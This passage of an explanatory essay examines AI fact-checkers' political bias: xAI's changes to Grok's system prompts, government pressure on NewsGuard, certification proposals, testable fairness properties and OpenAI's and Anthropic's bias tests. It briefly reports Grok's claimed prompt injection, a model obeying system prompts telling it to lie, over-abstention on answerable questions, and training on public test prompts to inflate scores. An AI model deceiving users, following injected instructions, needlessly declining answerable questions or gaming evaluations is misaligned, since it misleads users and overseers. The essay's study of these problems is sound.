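| Hidden instructions | Tell the model to distrust the police | The wording, if the company publishes it, or a sudden shift in answers |
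| Permitted sources | Block the police website | Sites that stop appearing among the links |
| Choice of claims | Skip the candidate's posts | A gap, if the full list of posts is public |
| Display | Show corrections of the candidate late or to few people | Missing or late corrections, but not how many people saw them |

The system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, is the easiest part to change because a new sentence takes effect without retraining. Changing a model through training is slower and leaves less to inspect. Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica told DW that Grok's "diet" of sources could be politically controlled, given Elon Musk's support for Donald Trump.

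Outsiders can watch for unannounced changes by asking the same questions every day. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions and the owner alters five verdicts, all about the governor. Overall accuracy moves by at most half a percentage point, which looks like ordinary variation. A list of the changed verdicts would reveal much more, provided the questions covered those five claims.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

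Grok is the best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's political answers. VentureBeat reported in *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* that in February 2025, users found Grok was ignoring sources that named Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorized change.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about the television company HBO. Trump had said that white South Africans faced genocide, but DW found no proof of this. Two days later, xAI again attributed Grok's behavior to an unauthorized change to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

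xAI did not disclose who had made the change or exactly what it was (*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*). Grok produced its own version of the instruction when users asked, but a model can hallucinate such text. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review process that the person responsible had bypassed, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

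xAI made the next changes officially. In June, a Grok answer stated that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. According to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions over the first weekend of July for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was generating praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On 11 July it added an instruction against blindly trusting mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored the earlier prompt.

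Because xAI had published these prompts, The New York Times could test their effect. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation, to Grok under successive versions of the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but associated the left with more violent incidents under the 6 July prompt.

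By 11 July, updates to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

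This is strong evidence that a few sentences can change a chatbot's politics, but weaker evidence about fact-checking, since many survey questions ask for opinions and the test did not measure accuracy. Musk describes his aim as political neutrality and maximal truth-seeking, and if he is right that established media lean left, telling Grok to distrust them could be a correction. Even if that made Grok more neutral, it still lacked independence, because its owner could object to an answer and have it changed within days. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own causes (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)).

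Publishing the prompts made only some of this visible. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks such prompts closely, found that a sentence xAI had blamed for the antisemitic replies was missing from its published history. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it takes effect. Users also noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions, even when nobody had asked for his views. They suspected further training or hidden instructions. xAI then changed the prompt to stop this, according to AiNews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*.

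Other companies have mostly disclosed less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts and Anthropic with publishing those for its Claude chat products, but found no such disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major laboratory that published the prompts for its chat products. xAI may have stopped updating its public copy, or Willison may not have counted xAI. Either way, readers can't assume that Grok still uses a prompt published in 2025.

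### A chatbot that contradicts its owner

Musk does not seem to control every answer Grok gives, since its answers often embarrass him. In November 2026, one criticized him for friendly dealings on X with a man whom Landymore (2026) describes as a Nazi in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*. Renault and colleagues found that Grok rates posts from Republican accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic ones, although Musk has backed a Republican president. The July 2025 updates also moved a third of the tested answers in the direction Musk was complaining about.

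These cases are evidence against simple capture, in which the owner's opinions determine the verdicts. They suggest that instructions give an owner only imprecise control, because everything the model learned in training also affects its answers. But an owner who wanted to affect an election wouldn't need to control every verdict. They could change the few answers that mattered most and leave thousands of others alone, including unflattering ones.

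Grok's criticism of Musk is evidence of independence only when it is accurate and nobody has engineered it. In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, then attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026)). In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads. If Grok's explanation is right, outsiders could manipulate it too.

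### Governments as customers and investigators

Governments can also pressure AI developers and fact-checkers. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only LLMs developed under two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. According to MeriTalk, the order's stated reason is that ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion lead to "the suppression or distortion of factual information".

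*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the budget director that December, explains to agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the two principles, and agency staff must have a way to report systems that break them. *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) found the guidance less political than the order and closer to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. The guidance is due to lapse in December 2027.

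A government may reasonably specify what it buys, and these rules do not apply to the answers the public gets. The rules could still affect those answers if a developer changed its model for everyone to avoid maintaining a separate federal version. The larger problem is that the order defines bias partly by naming DEI, a cause the president's opponents support. A later president could keep both principles but name a conservative cause instead, and developers would then have to meet a different definition of neutrality after each change of government.

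In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its rating methods, communications and customers. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Ferguson wrote that advertisers and advertising agencies may have used shared lists of "unsafe" news sites to organize illegal boycotts. He also wrote that the FTC had not singled out NewsGuard for its opinions, because it was one of 17 recipients of such demands. Ferguson had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading boycotts to censor conservative and independent media, and had pointed to congressional findings that a State Department office had funded it. For conservatives who accept this account, the government had already taken sides by helping to pay for the ratings.

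NewsGuard says that it rates sites by apolitical criteria and that the investigation is retaliation for journalism protected by the First Amendment. It handed over more than 41,000 pages, reported legal costs of over 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, and sued in February 2026. The free-speech group FIRE (2026), which represents NewsGuard, argues that the government should not use its power to censor journalism it opposes.

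The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, after settling with three large advertising companies. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* celebrated the withdrawal, but NewsGuard said the settlements made its position worse. The settlements bar the companies from steering advertising based on views about the "veracity of news reporting" unless a client explicitly asks, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. A similar condition on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic had already, in effect, stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

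A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). In a related case in August 2025, another judge ordered the FTC to halt its investigation of Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, after finding that "retaliatory animus" had motivated the investigation (Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025)). An appeals court kept that order in place that October.

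The FTC argues that its demand did not change what NewsGuard published. Even if that is true, a government can weaken a rating firm without changing its ratings, by raising its costs or cutting off its customers. Firms that see this happen might also rate the government's allies more generously, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Private funders have similar power. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, other platforms also withdrew support, according to *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026).

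In Europe the argument is mostly about regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. American critics, including Vice-President JD Vance and Republicans in Congress, call this censorship. They argue that platforms will remove lawful posts, including posts by Americans, to avoid the fines. The European Commission replies that the Act does not itself define which content is illegal, and that it gives users a right to challenge removals.

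Both arguments have some merit. The phrase "risk to public debate" is vague enough to invite political pressure, but the Act also makes hidden control harder by requiring yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and access to data for researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading account badges, not over a failure to remove particular opinions.

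### Who would judge the judges

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that institutions prohibit AI systems from making "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognized as such. A chatbot would break this rule if it said crime had doubled when the police table it had been given showed otherwise, but not if it correctly reported a table in which the police later found an error. Applying the standard does not require establishing what a model believes or whether anyone was harmed.

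They describe two kinds of institution to enforce it. A certifier examines a system before release, and an adjudicator rules on particular statements after somebody challenges them. A certifier needs full access to the system and a guarantee that the public gets the same version. xAI changed Grok's political instructions at least four times between 6 and 15 July 2025, so a certificate issued on 6 July would soon have been out of date. An adjudicator needs records of what the system said and in what context, which are easier to get for public replies on X than for private chats.

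A body that certifies AI systems, or one that adjudicates their claims, could become the partisan arbiter that people fear. Evans and colleagues describe how a party might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would then serve as precedents or help select the AI systems that make later rulings. An early partisan decision could therefore influence rulings long after those judges had left. A captured certifier might approve only "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor individual claims. To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues suggest basing rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent and letting AI systems state a disputed view if they add a suitable caveat.

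They also favour having several bodies, at least at first, though they acknowledge that this creates more opportunities for capture. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others. With five bodies, the chance that at least one is captured is 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), but the chance that three or more are captured is under 1%. Several bodies are therefore much safer than one if people follow the majority, but more dangerous if each camp can pick the body it likes. The calculation fails if one government can pressure all five.

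Compared on this basis, the main proposals have different weaknesses:

- **One public standard** would hold every developer to the same rule. Whoever writes it has great power, though, and the swing in trust in federal agencies after the last change of president suggests that half the country might reject it at any given time.
- **Open code and data** let critics rerun the system without anyone's permission, as researchers have done with Community Notes. For an LLM, a published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use, and even published training data may not explain a particular verdict.
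- **Outside audit** can cover material that a company won't publish. But somebody has to choose and pay the auditor, and an official with the power to demand records can use it as a weapon, which is what NewsGuard accuses the FTC of doing.

These measures work better together. A developer could publish each prompt automatically, keep a public log of every other change, and give auditors chosen by both camps access to the rest. An owner could still slant the checker, but doing so secretly would be riskier.

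### If each camp keeps its own checker

Competition avoids the need for an official judge of truth. If Grok is wrong about crime, people can switch to Perplexity, which gives xAI a reason to improve. Evans and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because customers can't detect every falsehood and may not care strongly about truthfulness. Companies also receive only part of the benefit when the public is better informed, so they may invest too little in truthfulness.

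Partisan users may also leave a checker because it was right about something unwelcome. Evans and colleagues mention the Trump supporters who lost trust in Fox News after it called the 2020 election for Joe Biden. A company trying to keep such users would correct them less often.

The available evidence suggests that liberals and conservatives tend to use different chatbots. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people in each group chose the chatbot that leaned their way, and on X, supporters of the two parties already favour different bots. But the division is far from complete, as more than a third of the conservatives in the experiment chose the left-leaning chatbot.

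Having several AI checkers may help more by exposing each one's mistakes than by making them compete for customers. The Times could show how unusual the public Grok's answers were partly because it could compare them with those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Contradictions between Grok and Perplexity also point to claims that somebody should examine. A platform could show the two verdicts side by side, so that one of the candidate's supporters who trusts only Grok would at least learn that another checker disagreed about crime. But the platform decides what to display, and X's owner also owns Grok.

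## The properties rival camps could check for themselves

When Grok and Perplexity disagree about the crime figures, a reader has to decide which one to believe. Assurances from the companies that own them won't help her much, and neither will a study by people she regards as opponents. She would have more reason to trust a checker if people on her own side had tested it and the other side could repeat the test and get the same result.

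Outsiders could test seven properties in this way. A checker can have some and lack others, so each property needs its own test.

| Property | Test an outsider can run | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates for both camps | Draw claims from each camp by a fixed rule, establish the truth from primary records, and count errors separately for true and false claims | A gap between the camps too large for chance |
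| The same verdict whoever asks and whoever made the claim | Repeat a claim, changing only the user's politics or the speaker's name | The verdict or its firmness changes |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Group verdicts by stated confidence and see how many are right, camp by camp | Verdicts at "90% sure" are right much more or less often than 90% of the time |
| Abstention when evidence is thin | Remove the decisive document, then restore it | A verdict without the document, or none with it |
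| Separation of fact from value | Submit a claim and its opposite | The checker tests different things, or rules on a value |
| Evidence open to inspection | Ask people from both camps to reach a verdict using only the cited pages | The pages don't open or don't support the verdict |
| Appeal and visible correction | Report known errors that hurt each camp and time the response | One camp waits longer, or the old verdict disappears without a trace |

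Measuring error rates requires someone to establish which claims are true. A panel drawn from both camps could do this using records such as the police table. The panel will disagree on some claims, and the testers should publish how many of each camp's claims they dropped for that reason, because the checker may do worst on those.

A checker's stated confidence can match its accuracy overall and still be biased between camps. Suppose a checker gives 200 verdicts at "90% sure", half of them on each camp's claims, and is right on 95 of Camp A's claims and 85 of Camp B's. Its overall accuracy is 90%, as stated, but it is underconfident about Camp A's claims and overconfident about Camp B's. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

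An average can also hide inconsistent verdicts. In AlDahoul and Zaki's study of posters' jobs, OLMo-2 gave different true-or-false verdicts within about 2% of the pairs that differed only in the poster's job. After training, reversals in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other, so the model's verdicts had almost no average bias, even though some posters would still have got a different verdict with a different job.

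Testers can favour a side too, by choosing convenient claims or by changing the rules once they know the results. When Chen and colleagues compared models with European parties, they left themselves less choice by including every motion voted on in a given period. A tester could likewise use every checkable claim from a set of debates. AlDahoul and Zaki fixed their decision rules before collecting data and stored them with a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody edits the files. They also varied details that can't affect a claim's truth, such as the poster's star sign. They counted an effect of training on job bias only if it was larger than the shifts these details produced.

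### Taking apart "immigration raises crime"

Suppose the candidate now posts that immigration raises crime. Imagine a city of one million residents who commit 10,000 violent offences a year. Over a year, 100,000 immigrants arrive and commit 600, while the existing residents still commit 10,000.

| What the post could mean | Evidence in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The city has more violent offences | They rose from 10,000 to 10,600 | True |
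| The city has more violent offences per resident | They fell from 1,000 to 964 per 100,000 | False |
| The immigrants offend more often than existing residents | 600 per 100,000 against 1,000 | False |
| Immigration changed how often existing residents offend | Their total stayed the same, but it might have changed without immigration | Unverifiable from these figures |
| The city should admit fewer immigrants | No figure can settle this | None |

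A plain "false" would favour the candidate's opponents, because it would be based on the rate of offending rather than the number of offences. The candidate's supporters could reply that 600 of the city's offences would not otherwise have happened. A plain "true" would favour the candidate, because many readers would take it to mean that immigrants are unusually dangerous, when in this example they offend less than their neighbours. "Misleading" has the same problem, because it assumes that readers will understand the post in one particular way.

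The verdict on whether immigration raises crime can depend on the definitions, data and comparison group used. "Immigrants" might include naturalised citizens or only people without legal status. If "crime" includes entering the country illegally, some immigration raises crime by definition. Arrest figures may exaggerate immigrants' offending if the police stop them more often, and may understate it if immigrant victims are afraid to report crimes. If the newcomers are mostly young men, comparing them with young men already in the city would show whether they offend more than similar residents, but not how much crime their arrival adds.

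The right answer can also depend on the country. Most American studies find lower arrest and imprisonment rates among immigrants than among people born in the United States, while official figures in Denmark and Sweden show higher offending rates among immigrants. A checker that applied the American result to a post about Sweden would be wrong, even if it described the American studies accurately.

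A fair answer would give the number, the rate and the comparison, and let readers judge the admissions policy. It could still be short: "Violent offences rose by 6%, but offences per resident fell by about 4%, and the newcomers offended less often than existing residents." The fact-checker still has to choose the order of the facts, but readers from either camp can find the fact that supports their side and the one that doesn't.

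To test whether a checker applies the same standard to both camps, an outsider can submit "immigration raises crime" and "immigration lowers crime" in separate conversations, without knowing which is true. A checker that judged one claim by the crime rate and the other by the number of crimes could rate both false, and so seem equally tough on both camps while using a different standard for each. A consistent checker would break both claims into the same parts and report the same figures.

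### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Companies that build chatbots have published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the charged liberal version uses the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version describes the country as "being invaded".

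OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 thinking, grade each answer for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond disagreeing about facts, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and strengthening the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
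- Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- A political refusal means declining a political question without a valid reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers scored above zero. Bias was small on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions shifted the answers most.

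OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure understates how often political answers are biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 575. That rate is still low, but it depends on how well the AI grader recognises bias.

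Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares the answers to paired prompts, using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

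| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

Anthropic considers the top four models roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is not entirely fair, because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

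The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views (46% for Opus 4.1 and 31% for Llama 4) and how often models refused (from almost never for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4).

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September report on its testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, scores Mythos 5.1 at 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for help persuading someone of a position, so it provides little evidence of better fact-checking.

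In October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the largely automated site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the figure. It ran its own test of 36 mirrored prompt pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, and two Claude models passed between 34 and 36 of them. This agrees with Anthropic's result but can't confirm it, because a model that treated only 95% of pairs evenly would still pass all 36 about 16% of the time.

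### What the scores leave out

Neither company's test measures whether a model makes more factual errors about one side's claims than the other's. If a model wrote two equally polished essays, one accurate and one full of invented statistics, Anthropic's grader could pass the pair unless it detected the inventions. OpenAI also left out web search, so its scores don't cover which sources the model chooses. Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that OpenAI never really defines bias and instead tests how the chatbot behaves towards users.

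The September system card shows why honesty needs a separate test. When Mythos 5.1 assessed the harm as low, it obeyed system prompts telling it to lie more often than recent Claude models did. A model that obeyed such prompts equally from either party would be even-handed but still untrustworthy.

The use of AI judges is another weakness, though Anthropic did check whether different judges agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%. But judges trained on similar text can agree because they miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that the judges differed systematically. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user requested.

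AI judges may be least reliable where small differences matter. In Fu and colleagues' study of political sycophancy, three AI judges ranked the models' normal political leanings almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91 between pairs of judges. Those correlations fell to between 0.38 and 0.76 when the judges scored how far answers shifted after a user gave both a political description and an opinion.

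People from both camps could act as judges instead. In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in LLMs' answers on contentious subjects (reported in Harrison, 2025). This agreement is more persuasive than a developer's own score because the Democrats were criticising a slant towards their own side. But these are perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted.

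The choice of test can change the result completely. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or politician named, and asked which was more plausible. For the American parties, the models chose the Democrats for positive statements 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. For negative statements, they chose the Democrats 43 times and the Republicans 580 times. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet.

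These figures exaggerate the bias in ordinary answers, because a model with a very slight preference will pick the same party every time if it has to choose. But the test supplied no evidence, so a good fact-checker would have declined to choose, and five of the six models never declined on the more neutrally worded pairs. The test is therefore more useful for showing whether models abstain when they should than for measuring how strongly they favour Democrats.

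### Can a fact-checker be neutral?

Some researchers think that no test could show an AI system to be neutral, because none can be. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as the absence of bias. Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. A neutral system would have no political bias at all.
2. People judge bias from their own political standpoint, so no answer will count as unbiased for everyone.
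3. Bias enters an AI system through its training data, its algorithms and its interactions with users, and developers can't remove all of it.

It follows that no AI system is completely neutral. The second premise is strongest for questions of emphasis and value. People can reasonably disagree about whether an answer on immigration should begin with the 600 offences or the lower rate. The premise is weaker for narrow factual claims, because both camps can check that 10,600 is more than 10,000. The third premise is plausible about a whole system, but it doesn't show that every verdict is biased or that all systems are equally biased.

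Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Some apply to single answers, such as refusing a question or presenting several reasonable views. Others apply to a whole system, such as disclosing its biases, or to the range of systems available, such as offering people a choice of different ones. Several of these suit a chatbot discussing policy better than a fact-checker. For example, a fact-checker that refused to assess any political claim would favour nobody's opinion, but it would leave political falsehoods uncorrected.

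Fisher and colleagues also argue that complete neutrality isn't always desirable. In fact-checking, it can create what journalists call false balance. If 18 good studies find that a policy had no effect and two weak ones find that it did harm, giving each side two paragraphs would mislead readers into thinking that researchers are evenly divided, and would help the camp with the weaker case.

Anthropic's test is open to this objection because it scores answers higher when their evidence is similarly strong. That makes sense for two persuasive essays on a question of values. For "argue that vaccines cause autism" and "argue that they don't", the model would have to invent evidence for one side or withhold it from the other. Anthropic's stated aims avoid this problem, since Claude should stay factually accurate and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.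 But the test's score can't show whether a model recognises when there is a consensus.

Defenders of a biased checker could always claim that the evidence favoured one side. A tester can distinguish bias from a real difference in the evidence by swapping the evidence. The tester gives the checker a table for an invented country in which immigrants offend at half the rate of other residents, then the same table with the labels reversed. A fair checker should reject the claim "immigrants offend more" with the first table and accept it with the second, with equal confidence both times. If its confidence is 95% with one table and 70% with the other, it is holding the two conclusions to different standards. The country has to be invented because a checker may have good reason to doubt a table that contradicts other evidence about a real one.

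### Where the properties conflict

Even a developer who accepted all seven properties would have to make choices that people can reasonably dispute.

When one camp posts more false claims, a checker with equal error rates for both camps will flag more of that camp's posts, as the example of Camps A and B showed. A designer should still choose equal error rates, but the camp flagged more often may never accept that it posts more false claims. Publishing the unflagged claims too would at least let that camp look for falsehoods the checker missed on the other side.

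Requiring both camps to agree reduces the number of accurate notes that appear. Suppose again that each camp independently approves 70% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones, and that volunteers have written 100 of each. If a note needs approval from both camps, 49 accurate notes and 4 inaccurate ones appear. If approval from either camp is enough, 91 accurate notes and 36 inaccurate ones appear. The designer has to decide how many more inaccurate notes to accept in exchange for more accurate ones. A compromise would be to publish every verdict on the checker's own page and attach to posts only those that both camps approve, although far fewer people would see the rest.

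The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering shows the conflict between caution and usefulness. Its questions are about people in short passages, only some of which contain the answer. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 correctly declined to answer 98.6% of the time when the answer was missing. But when the passage contained the answer, it got only 72.4% right, compared with 88.1% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because it chose "cannot be determined". A fact-checker with this habit would call the crime claim unverifiable even when it had the police table.

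A better model can reduce this conflict. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% when the answer was missing and 89.9% when it was present. But when it had to answer factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

The designer therefore has to decide how bad a wrong verdict is. If a right verdict counts as +1, a wrong one as −*k* and an abstention as 0, the checker should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50% if a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, 80% if it does four times as much harm, and 90% if it does nine times as much. The rule works only if the checker's confidence matches its accuracy, and the designer must use the same *k* for both camps. Requiring 90% confidence to call one party's claims false but only 50% for the other's would be partisan even if every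 confidence figure were accurate.

Openness can make a checker easier to manipulate. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun its test. But a developer could train a model on those prompts, and the model would then score well without being fairer on new ones. There is no evidence here that Anthropic did this, but a public test becomes less informative as developers get to know it. A published list of trusted sources would help readers judge the checker, but it would also show propagandists which sites to imitate or plant stories on.

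Openness also helps expose manipulation. Truong and colleagues, for example, used X's published code to find out how easily dishonest raters could hide notes. So the designer has to choose what to publish immediately and what to delay. Readers need the evidence for each verdict immediately, but test questions can stay secret until the test is over, as long as the testers publish a checksum beforehand to prove that they didn't change the questions. Each camp could also write half of the questions and keep them from the developer and the other camp until the test ends.

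### Appeals and a public record of errors

Even a checker that passed every test would make mistakes, and the people it wronged would need a way to get them corrected. Complaining to a chatbot in the same conversation isn't much of an appeal, because it may repeat its error or give in just because the user insists. An appeal should depend on new evidence or a specific fault in the old evidence, and somebody other than the original checker should decide it. Outsiders could test the procedure by submitting justified and unjustified appeals on behalf of each camp, then comparing how many of each kind each camp wins.

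Platforms have tried limited forms of appeal. X lets people whose posts have a Community Note request another review by contributors, but the reviewers still vote under the same formula, so a camp that blocked or approved a note before can do so again. Meta's notes have no appeal. The European Union's right to challenge a platform's decisions covers removed posts, but it might not help someone a chatbot has wrongly called a liar in a public reply.

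Appeals can create bias. Suppose a checker makes 50 errors against each camp. Camp A is well organised and appeals 40 of its 50, while Camp B appeals only 10, and all the appeals succeed. That leaves 10 uncorrected errors against Camp A and 40 against Camp B. Yet the public record would suggest that the checker was biased against Camp A, because it would show 40 admitted mistakes against Camp A and only 10 against Camp B. To avoid this, the developer would also have to recheck a random sample of verdicts that nobody had appealed.

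A useful correction stays attached to the original verdict and gives the date and reason for the change. Anthropic did this on a small scale with its bias test. Eleven days after publishing the results, it corrected the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, and recorded both figures in a dated change log. People who read the wrong verdict should also learn of the change. Meta's former fact-checking programme notified users who had shared a false post, and a checker could also notify users who had shared one of its mistaken verdicts.

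So far, outsiders have compiled most records of AI fact-checkers' errors. Full Fact's list, for example, describes what went wrong but not how many questions the organisation asked. A developer's own log could include that number, along with each error's subject, whom it hurt, how long the correction took and how many people had seen the original. But publishing the log would give critics a list of the developer's failures, and a rival that published nothing might look more reliable. Developers therefore have little reason to publish first unless platforms, customers or the law require the same record from all of them.
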